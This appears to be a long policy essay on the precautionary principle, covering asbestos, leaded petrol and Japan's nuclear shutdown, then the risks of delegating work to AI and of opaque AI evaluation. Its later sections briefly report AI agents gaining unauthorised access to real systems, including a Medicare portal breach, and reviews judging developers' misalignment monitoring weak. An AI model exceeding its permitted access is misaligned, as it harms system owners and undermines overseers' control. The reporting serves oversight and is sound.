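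The figures leave out what the earlier ban would have cost. Asbestos was used to insulate boilers, line brakes and slow fires, and manufacturers did not have substitutes for most uses until the 1970s. Some substitutes were much older, though. Many American oil refineries were using mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s and 1950s. A ban in 1965 would have cost more than one in 1993, but it is hard to see how the extra cost could have come close to outweighing 41 billion guilders and 34,000 victims.

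Gee and Greenberg also put the cost of future asbestos deaths in Europe at €400 billion. They multiplied 400,000 deaths, the top of their range, by €1 million, a value per life that was common in transport studies. This is the cost of the disease rather than of delay, because by then no government could have prevented most of those deaths.

### How economists price harm

The European Environment Agency's 2013 volume has a chapter on such estimates by Mikael Skou Andersen and David Owain Clubb. For leaded petrol, economists started from research on how much lead lowers children's IQ. Each lost point reduces lifetime earnings by about 2 to 3 per cent. Andersen and Clubb report a resulting cost of €1.50 per gram of lead emitted in a city. Petrol contained about a gram of lead per litre until the 1970s, and they calculate that the damage came to 4 to 6 per cent of GDP in European countries. That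 calculation seems to apply the city figure to all petrol, including petrol burned on country roads, so the result may be too high, though it leaves out heart disease in adults.

The figure of €1.50 also depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future cost for each year until it occurs. Andersen and Clubb used 1.4 per cent. An American study that used 10 per cent estimated the damage at 8 cents a gram, in 1983 prices, and a European one that did not discount estimated it at €5.90, in 2004 prices. The discount rate has a large effect because children lose the income decades later. A loss of €100 in fifty years' time counts as €50 today at 1.4 per cent, but as only 85 cents at 10 per cent, a rate at which hardly any slow-acting hazard would be worth preventing.

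Companies use discount rates as high as 10 per cent to judge their investments, but a society has less reason to, since it can expect to still exist when the benefits arrive. Small differences in the rate matter over long periods. In Nicholas Stern's review for the British government, raising the rate from 1.3 to 2.8 per cent cut the estimated cost of unchecked climate change from 14.7 to 4.2 per cent of GDP. Stern estimated that preventing it would cost about 1 per cent of GDP and was unlikely to cost more than 3.5 per cent, so his advice to act still held at the higher rate.

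Estimates of the cost of air pollution depend on how economists value a death. Research on 500,000 Americans linked long exposure to higher death rates. Most victims are over 65 and may lose only a few years of life, whereas someone killed on the road loses 30 or 40 on average. The European Commission put the cost to the 25 member states at €427 billion a year when it counted deaths, and at €276 billion when it counted lost years of life. This choice need not change the decision on whether to cut pollution, because a kilogram of sulphur dioxide did €5 to €9 of damage and the cheapest ways of preventing its emission cost less than €1.

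Researchers predicted that by 2050 the international controls on ozone-depleting chemicals would be preventing 47,000 cases of skin cancer a year in north-western Europe. Most kinds of skin cancer are rarely fatal, so this would mean about 500 fewer deaths. With other health effects added in the proportion found by American studies, the benefit was at least €3 billion a year. The controls also slowed global warming, because the same chemicals trap heat. Andersen and Clubb value that at €2,150 billion over two decades, assuming a price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. An estimate of *L* made in 1987 from skin cancer alone would have missed this larger climate benefit.

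These hazards had all proved real before anyone estimated their cost, so the estimates need not allow for the chance that the warning was false. The harm from nitrate in drinking water was still uncertain when its cost was estimated. In 1998 the European Union dropped a precautionary guide value of 25 milligrams per litre for lack of proof and kept only the legal limit of 50. An American study later found more bladder cancer among women in Iowa who drank water high in nitrate, while a Dutch one found no increase, perhaps because Dutch tap water contains little nitrate. Andersen and Clubb used estimates based mainly on the Iowa study to put the health cost in Britain at €2.6 billion a year.

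It is useful to know that the sum could be as large as €2.6 billion, but that figure assumes the link is real. Someone who gives the link a 20 per cent chance should compare €520 million with the cost to farmers.

### The critics of precaution

The Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and his co-author Adam Wildavsky argue in an Econlib article that supporters of the precautionary principle assume regulation does no harm to health, when they ought to prove it. Regulation can do harm by making people poorer, for instance. The Wildavskys cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as well as removing every hazard from his workplace. If the estimate is right, expensive rules against tiny risks cause deaths, although nobody can identify the victims.

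They also doubt that governments can foresee most dangers. Preventing a harm requires knowing what it will be, how likely it is, and which remedy will not make things worse. They would rather build up wealth, knowledge and organisations that can deal with whatever happens, a strategy they call resilience.

John Graham, who directed a centre for risk analysis at Harvard, objected to how regulators measured risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency aimed to limit the risk from factory emissions to one extra death per million people exposed for a lifetime. According to the Wildavskys, it assessed this risk for an imaginary person who spent seventy years within 200 metres of the factory, outdoors all day. Regulators who assume this exaggerate the harm, while the cost of compliance is real.

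In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the more general objection that a rule against anything that might cause serious harm forbids every option. It would rule out nuclear power because of accidents, coal because of smoke, and expensive electricity because people die in cold homes. It would also rule out doing nothing, which can cause serious harm too.

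Sunstein's objection defeats a rule of that kind, but few governments have adopted one. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective" measures, and the agency's definition requires weighing the pros and cons of action and inaction. The San Francisco ordinance that the Wildavskys quote leaves out "cost-effective", so their criticism applies better to it. They are also right that the agency says too little in its asymmetry argument about people a restriction might harm.

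A restriction that could harm people would not necessarily harm many. In 1967 *The Lancet* opposed a general ban on asbestos because asbestos "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". An early argument for asbestos was that it could have prevented 95 per cent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires around the world in the 1870s and 1880s, or about 105 deaths a year. In the mid-1990s asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain alone. Asbestos also saved lives in brakes and other uses, but *The Lancet* offered little evidence that no other material could replace it there.

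The link between wealth and health is also weaker than the Wildavskys suggest, partly because healthy people find it easier to earn money. Resilience is a sensible strategy against harms that appear quickly and can be repaired. It would not have helped with mesothelioma, because by the time people could learn from the first deaths, the exposures that would cause the next forty years of cases had already happened.

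### Japan's nuclear shutdown

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan closed its other reactors over the next fourteen months. Power companies burned more imported coal, oil and gas instead, at an extra cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. Household electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions.

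*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) estimated how many people died because of the higher electricity prices, using monthly data from 21 large cities for 2007 to 2014. Prices rose at different times in different regions, and rose most in those that had relied heavily on nuclear power. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of price from the effect of national changes such as energy-saving appeals.

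They first found that households cut their electricity use by about 3 per cent when the price rose by 10 per cent. They then found that each extra hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by 0.028 per cent compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C. Finally, they found that a 10 per cent rise in the electricity price increased the effect of a freezing hour by about a third. Prices made no clear difference in milder or hotter weather.

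The result was 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. These cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the researchers put the national total at over 4,500. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), stated in its abstract that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The 2021 abstract omits that sentence, although the article still makes the comparison. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, the researchers went further and suggested that the decision "caused more harm than good".

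The comparison depends on the national figure of 4,500 deaths. The 1,280 deaths they estimated directly are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation together. To get from 1,280 to 4,500, they assumed that the rest of Japan had the same weather as the big cities and responded to prices in the same way. But Sapporo has about 2,000 freezing hours a year and Tokyo about 43, so the national figure depends heavily on where people live.

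Comparing the shutdown with the accident is also the wrong test, because closing the other reactors could only prevent a future accident. On deaths alone, preventing a second accident like Fukushima would not justify 4,500 deaths, even if that accident were certain. If the next accident might kill 50,000 people, the shutdown would break even at a 9 per cent chance of such an accident in those four years. A full comparison would also weigh the contaminated land and lost homes against the air pollution from fossil fuels.

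#### Disputed deaths in summer

The response to the shortage included higher prices and government campaigns asking people to save electricity, with regional targets of up to 15 per cent in summer. The government recommended setting air conditioners no lower than 28°C, or using fans. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compares regions with different targets and finds that these campaigns increased deaths, particularly on very hot days. It estimates nearly 7,710 additional deaths a year, and calculates that prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use.

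*Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study, found the opposite. It compared the summers of 2008 to 2010 with those of 2011 and 2012. In the 15 prefectures that cut their electricity use most, the risk of dying from heat fell by 5 to 9 per cent, while it barely changed elsewhere. In Tokyo, heat was not significantly deadlier on days when people saved more electricity. Perhaps people took more care in the heat because they knew they were using less air conditioning, but the study could not test this.

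He and Tanaka's study covered more years and used the official targets, which may explain some of the difference, but the two results are hard to reconcile. Neither study establishes how many people died of cold, since Kim and colleagues studied only the warm months and He and Tanaka found most of the harm in summer. The winter estimate has some outside support, because American research has found that cheaper heating reduces winter deaths.

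The shutdown probably killed people, as the critics would have predicted, but the figure of 4,500 is uncertain. Not all the deaths linked to saving electricity were due to precaution, either. The earthquake had wrecked several power stations, so eastern Japan would have been short of electricity in 2011 whatever the government decided about the remaining reactors.

### Smaller steps

Japan first closed the reactors in areas with a high risk of earthquakes, then the others. It could have stopped after the first stage, or helped old people pay for heating. Supporters of precaution can answer many of the critics' objections by choosing measures that cost less and are easier to reverse.

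In the earlier example, a full restriction costs £1 billion and prevents £10 billion of harm if the hazard is real. Suppose a smaller measure costs £200 million and prevents £6 billion of that harm. It is worth taking if the probability that the hazard is real is above 3.3 per cent. Extending it to the full restriction costs another £800 million and prevents another £4 billion of harm, which is worthwhile only above 20 per cent. At 15 per cent, the simple rule favoured the full restriction over doing nothing, but the smaller measure is better than either.

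Germany did something similar in 1985, when it began to tax leaded and unleaded petrol at different rates. Several other countries copied this policy, and hardly anyone objected by the time the European Union banned leaded petrol in 2000. France's 1997 asbestos ban allowed temporary exemptions for products that had no safer substitute, and the government reviewed them every year.

A cheap measure can also achieve very little. Britain's 1931 dust rules cost the asbestos industry less than a ban would have, but they left most users unprotected and gave the impression that the government had dealt with the problem. Smaller steps work best when a government also pays for the research needed to decide the next step and sets a date for reviewing the current one.

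### Whether restrictions encourage innovation

The cost of acting also depends on how restrictions affect innovation. In 2001 the European Environment Agency wrote that regulators had to balance being too restrictive on innovation against being too permissive. By 2013 the agency said there was "increasing evidence" that precaution does not stifle innovation and can encourage it, especially alongside well-designed rules or taxes. If so, restrictions cost less than they appear to.

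The reasoning is plausible. Artificially low prices and cartels among asbestos companies kept out substitutes for asbestos. A restriction makes the hazardous product more expensive or takes it off the market, which gives other firms a reason to develop something better.

The agency's main example is Japan's campaign against air pollution. In 1975 pollution control took up 18 per cent of the country's capital investment. The OECD found that the effect on output, jobs, prices and trade was "practically negligible", and Japanese companies later held many of the patents for pollution control equipment. This is good evidence that strict rules need not damage an economy, but weaker evidence that they increase innovation overall, because nobody knows what the same money would have produced if companies had spent it on something else.

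Japan's nuclear shutdown had nearly the opposite effect, at least at first. Power companies brought old and often idle plants back into use. Fossil fuels went from 62 to 88 per cent of electricity generation in four years, while the share of renewable energy changed little. This was partly because four years is a short time to build a new energy system. The companies had to replace almost a third of the country's electricity within fourteen months, so they used the plants they already had.

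Restrictions can also direct innovation towards the wrong substitute, as when American rules on cleaner petrol increased the use of MTBE. They can favour large firms too. The agency warns that the high cost of developing genetically modified crops is already creating monopolies, but compulsory safety tests add to that cost. The agency claims only that precaution can encourage innovation, and these examples don't refute that. Still, a government should be wary of subtracting the value of future inventions from the cost of a restriction unless there is at least a working prototype.

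## What is being warned of when people delegate to AI

A government weighing early action on AI against waiting would first have to decide which harm to estimate. AI delegation means handing tasks, decisions or supervision to AI systems, and individuals, firms and governments all do it. Examples include a doctor letting software look for growths in a patient's bowel and a company having an AI system write its code. People who say delegation has gone too far may have any of three harms in mind, and the evidence for each is very different.

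| Warning | Example | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skills | A doctor finds fewer growths when the software is off | Plausible, with partial and conflicting evidence |
| Human checking becomes nominal | A programmer approves AI-written code after a glance | Demonstrated in experiments, with only partial evidence from workplaces |
| Institutions stop depending on people and so stop serving them | A government that lives off taxes on AI lets its schools decline | Argued from theory |

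The harms can also make each other worse. A doctor who has lost skill at finding growths is less able to notice when the software misses one.

### How much people already delegate

The most detailed figures come from AI companies, which probably delegate far more than most employers. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. In the same post, Anthropic proposed that AI developers also publish how well they oversee their AI agents.

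Google DeepMind described a larger role for people. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and AI had not significantly sped up research and development as a whole. The two companies' percentages are not comparable, because AI may still have written a change that a person steered. In late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the situation changed quickly or Kavukcuoglu meant something looser than a measured speed-up.

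*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that AI's help explained much of the change. The estimate is rough. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and AI was mainly helping researchers, not working alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of what METR found.

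Ordinary users delegate too. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude. People delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, so people don't delegate only because they lack the skill.

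AI systems still need checking. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that scored highest on its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

### Lost skills

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

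*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the kind of patient or the time of year might explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence that medical AI had made doctors less skilled.

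A Norwegian trial then found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (growth) of any kind measuring 5 millimetres or more.

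| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise to 39.5 per cent was statistically significant. Between the first phase and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same, a split that looks like chance.

The trial also has limits. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group was also still learning the job over roughly two years, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill.

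For experienced doctors, the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both report changes in the odds of finding something, meaning the number of examinations that found something divided by the number that did not. The Polish data are consistent with a fall in the odds of 11 to 47 per cent, and the Norwegian data with anything from a fall of 24 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. A fall of 11 to 24 per cent would therefore fit both. It would lower the share of examinations in which the experienced Norwegian doctors found something from 28 per cent to between 23 and 26 per cent. The comparison is loose, since one study counted adenomas and the other counted larger polyps, but the Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate loss.

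The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on, and a habit of looking less carefully may be easier to reverse than lost knowledge. This is more reassuring for a hospital that gives up the software altogether than for one that uses it every day except during an occasional breakdown.

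Not all studies find that doctors lose skill when they use AI. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after the software was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors and used existing records.

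People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In an experiment that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, which seems to depend more on how people use AI than on whether they use it.

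Workers' own opinions are weaker evidence. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, and found both hope and concern about how AI was changing their work. Such a survey can show that people are worried about their skills, but finding out whether they have lost any requires testing them without AI.

### Checking in name only

A person who approves whatever an AI system produces adds very little protection, even if the rules call this human oversight. Experiments have repeatedly found that people tend to accept a machine's wrong answers, which psychologists call automation bias.

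In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the advice, which was correct for the first 10 scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the advice was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they often followed bad advice. A real system would probably be wrong less often, which would give its users even less reason to distrust it.

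Growing output makes the problem worse. Suppose a programmer has five hours a day to review AI-written changes, 2 per cent of which contain a serious fault. With 10 changes a day, each gets half an hour, and the programmer might catch 90 per cent of the faults, missing one about every 50 working days. With 100 changes a day, each gets three minutes. If the programmer now catches only half of the faults, that leaves one missed fault every day. A tenfold increase in output has led to fifty times as many missed faults, but the programmer will hardly notice, because about 99 per cent of approvals are still correct.

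Anthropic faces something like this pressure. Human review of code had become a bottleneck there by the time Claude was writing 80 per cent of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But the bottleneck also suggests that people were still reading the code, since approving everything at a glance takes hardly any time. Checking is more likely to become a formality when a company removes the bottleneck without hiring more reviewers.

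Overruling an AI system also gets harder to justify as the system improves. The Next Web describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choices matched or beat the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. At the April rate, a researcher who always deferred to Claude at those points would usually have done at least as well, but would have accepted a worse choice about a third of the time.

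People can trust a system too little as well as too much. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the detection software, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to use it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The breast-scan experiment cannot show whether too little or too much trust is more common in hospitals.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude for "situational disempowerment", which includes cases where a chatbot might lead someone to believe something false, make a value judgement that is not really their own, or act against their own values. For instance, a chatbot might write a whole message to someone's partner, which the person then sends unchanged. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for such harm, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships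 and lifestyle.

Even at a rate of less than one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases daily. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the person did afterwards. It also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, so a company that relies on satisfaction scores would tend to miss the problem or even make it worse.

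Researchers have shown that people follow wrong advice from AI, but not that oversight has become a formality in most workplaces. An employer could test its own oversight by planting known errors in AI-written work and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would cost much less than waiting for a serious failure.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power. Of the warnings about delegating to AI, this one has the largest stakes and is the hardest to test.

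The warning is that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need their work. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

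If AI does the work instead, the government loses that reason to look after people. Suppose spending £10 billion more on schools eventually brings in an extra £12 billion in tax from better-paid workers. Even a selfish government would spend the money. If wages shrink to a quarter of their former size and the return on schooling shrinks with them, the same spending brings in only £3 billion, and school funding then depends entirely on whether voters can insist on it.

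Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate influence to weaken too. Firms that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, win rules that suit them, and earn more. Institutions already gain from some things that harm people, and AI systems may pursue those gains more efficiently. Competition makes it hard to stop delegating to AI, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. People might eventually be unable to influence decisions or even get what they need to survive.

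Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on how much of people's influence comes from their labour. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, whose work they no longer need, so votes also give people some influence. This evidence is imperfect, because workers have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves, which gives them reasons to support this spending.

Oil states are the closest existing comparison. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, points out that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and so need their citizens' labour less. It also claims that most people there live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are high-income countries where citizens have little political power but many live comfortably. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. These cases suggest that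 a government whose income doesn't depend on its people can ignore them, but that strong institutions can prevent this if they already exist. A state run by AI, however, might not need the human soldiers and officials that oil states still rely on.

#### Objections

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the fullest published objection. He argues that gradual scenarios like this one treat technology as the main force in history, leave out conflict, and include feedback that worsens the danger but not feedback that would slow it. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which he finds unlikely given how people have responded to earlier technologies. He expects protest movements, countermovements, and countries taking different paths, so a trend might branch or reverse.

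This is a good reason to doubt that present trends will continue smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect people to succeed in resisting. Strikes and mass refusals to cooperate work because institutions need the people who take part, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will disappear. Opposition would therefore have to come early. Jedlička also counts lock-in among the social forces that such scenarios neglect, and lock-in would make delegation harder to reverse.

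Concern may achieve little by itself, and Anthropic is a small example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging AI developers to slow down. METR's assessment, which ran until late October, found that Anthropic was still speeding up. Six weeks is too short to judge the essay's effect, but a company has little reason to slow down alone if its competitors won't.

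*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more narrowly that people can depend on AI without losing power to it. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both their meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A city that runs its buses with AI depends on it, but voters keep their influence if they can replace the system or the mayor. The paper also notes that people could lose that influence while remaining numerous and prosperous, so rising incomes would not disprove the warning.

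*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss would be hardest to notice in culture. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI-made culture changed those wants, people might never feel that they had lost anything. This could be true, but it makes the warning too easy to defend, because complaints and silence would both count as evidence for it. Researchers could test the warning by comparing people who use a lot of AI-made culture with similar people who use little, or by recording people's values before and after they start using it.

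Evidence about individuals supports the larger argument only indirectly. *Who's in Charge?* describes a possible link, in which teams of people and AI outcompete all-human teams even though their work reflects human values less well. That would be an example of the mechanism, but the study of conversations did not look for it. For now, the warning about institutions rests on reasoning and on comparisons such as the one with oil states.

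### AI warnings that proved exaggerated

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and released larger and larger versions over the next nine months. When it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

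Anyone could download the full GPT-2 model after November 2019, and the feared flood of fake text did not follow. A warning can look false because people heeded it, but that does not explain this case very well. The warning was exaggerated for GPT-2, though less so for language models in general, since much better later models have made spam and impersonation easier. The staged release also did little harm, since other researchers had to wait only nine months.

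In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, and anyone who had followed his advice would have helped create a shortage. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had mainly considered how well software could read images, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the result.

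The press has also raised alarms about AI. In 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented their own language. The researchers had forgotten to reward the chatbots for using proper English, and they changed the experiment because they wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people.

These examples were chosen because they failed, so they cannot show how often AI warnings prove false. Mazur could sort his 31 warnings into true and false because scientists had had decades to study them. Anyone sorting AI warnings the same way would have to leave many of the most important ones undecided, including the one about institutions. They would also need a rule for forecasts like Hinton's, which may prove right about what AI can do but wrong by decades about when people will rely on it.

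## Which patterns carry over to AI delegation

A pattern from the history of asbestos or leaded petrol carries over to AI delegation only if the conditions that produced it are present. Asbestos kills people decades after exposure because its fibres stay in the lungs, and AI has no similar mechanism. But officials also learned of the danger late because nobody had surveyed the workers. An employer who introduces AI without testing what its staff can do alone likewise lacks the information to notice early if their skills decline.

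This test helps predict how people will handle a warning, but it does not show whether the warning is true, because a company would also hold most of the evidence about a harmless product.

### Evidence held by the producer

The companies that made leaded petrol dominated research on it because the government funded none and few outsiders could repeat the companies' studies. AI developers have a similar advantage. Anyone can test a released model, but only the developer can see its unreleased models, the records of what they did, and how its staff use them.

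Anthropic publishes some of this information in risk reports. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

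The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The gap between the two versions is far smaller than the one between what British ministers said about beef and what their advisers had told them, but in both cases the doubts were in documents that the public could not read.

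Anthropic has since let outsiders see more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything, because some information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators will study that information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review, which relied entirely on the company's internal report. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that the company cannot veto what the six publish. It can, however, require redactions.

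Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of its research speed, saying it was withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. METR did keep the right to tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because a verdict is not enough, even from a trusted evaluator. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify. With published evidence, other scientists could reach their own conclusions, competitors could copy safety methods that work, and everyone could see which evaluators are good. If people couldn't judge the evaluators,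 a company might choose a lenient one.

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI too can redact confidential information, and it can ask for publication delays. These arrangements are mostly voluntary. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

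The pattern therefore carries over, although outsiders have gained access much sooner than they did with leaded petrol. Their access is still incomplete. METR can study what Anthropic's models do, but hospitals and schools hold the evidence on whether their own people are losing skills, if anyone has collected it.

### Late reports of incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". That three-month delay is short compared with the histories of asbestos and benzene, but long enough for a company to release a new model and for an attacker to use the same weakness.

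Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law would probably have helped Australia. California's law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, and developers report to the state's emergency office, not to the foreign government whose system was breached.

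The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers an incident, and discovery can take longer than reporting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January 2026, until August, when it was assembling transcripts to give to METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

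A 72-hour deadline would not have shortened that seven-month gap. The prospect of outsiders reading the records did more, since it led the company to find transcripts that its own search had missed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, mentions that Anthropic also failed for eleven months to notice a hole in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse.

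Delays in responding to environmental and health hazards had two parts, the time before anyone investigated and the time before anyone acted. Both recur with AI, but so far they have lasted only months. The pattern carries over only partly, because the incidents that come to light this quickly are the easiest to record, such as break-ins, and nobody has to report that a firm's reviewers have stopped reading what they approve.

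### Slow effects without a baseline

By the time scientists asked how much lead was natural in human blood, everyone had been exposed to petrol fumes, so there was no unexposed group to compare against. Skill lost through delegation to AI poses the same problem, because researchers can't show that doctors have become worse at finding growths unless they know how good the doctors were before they used AI.

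The Polish centres could make that comparison because hospitals already record how often each doctor finds adenomas, as a measure of quality. Few occupations have similar records. If a law firm tries to find out in 2030 whether its lawyers have become worse at spotting bad clauses, it will probably have no figures from 2022, and it may not find any lawyers working without AI for comparison.

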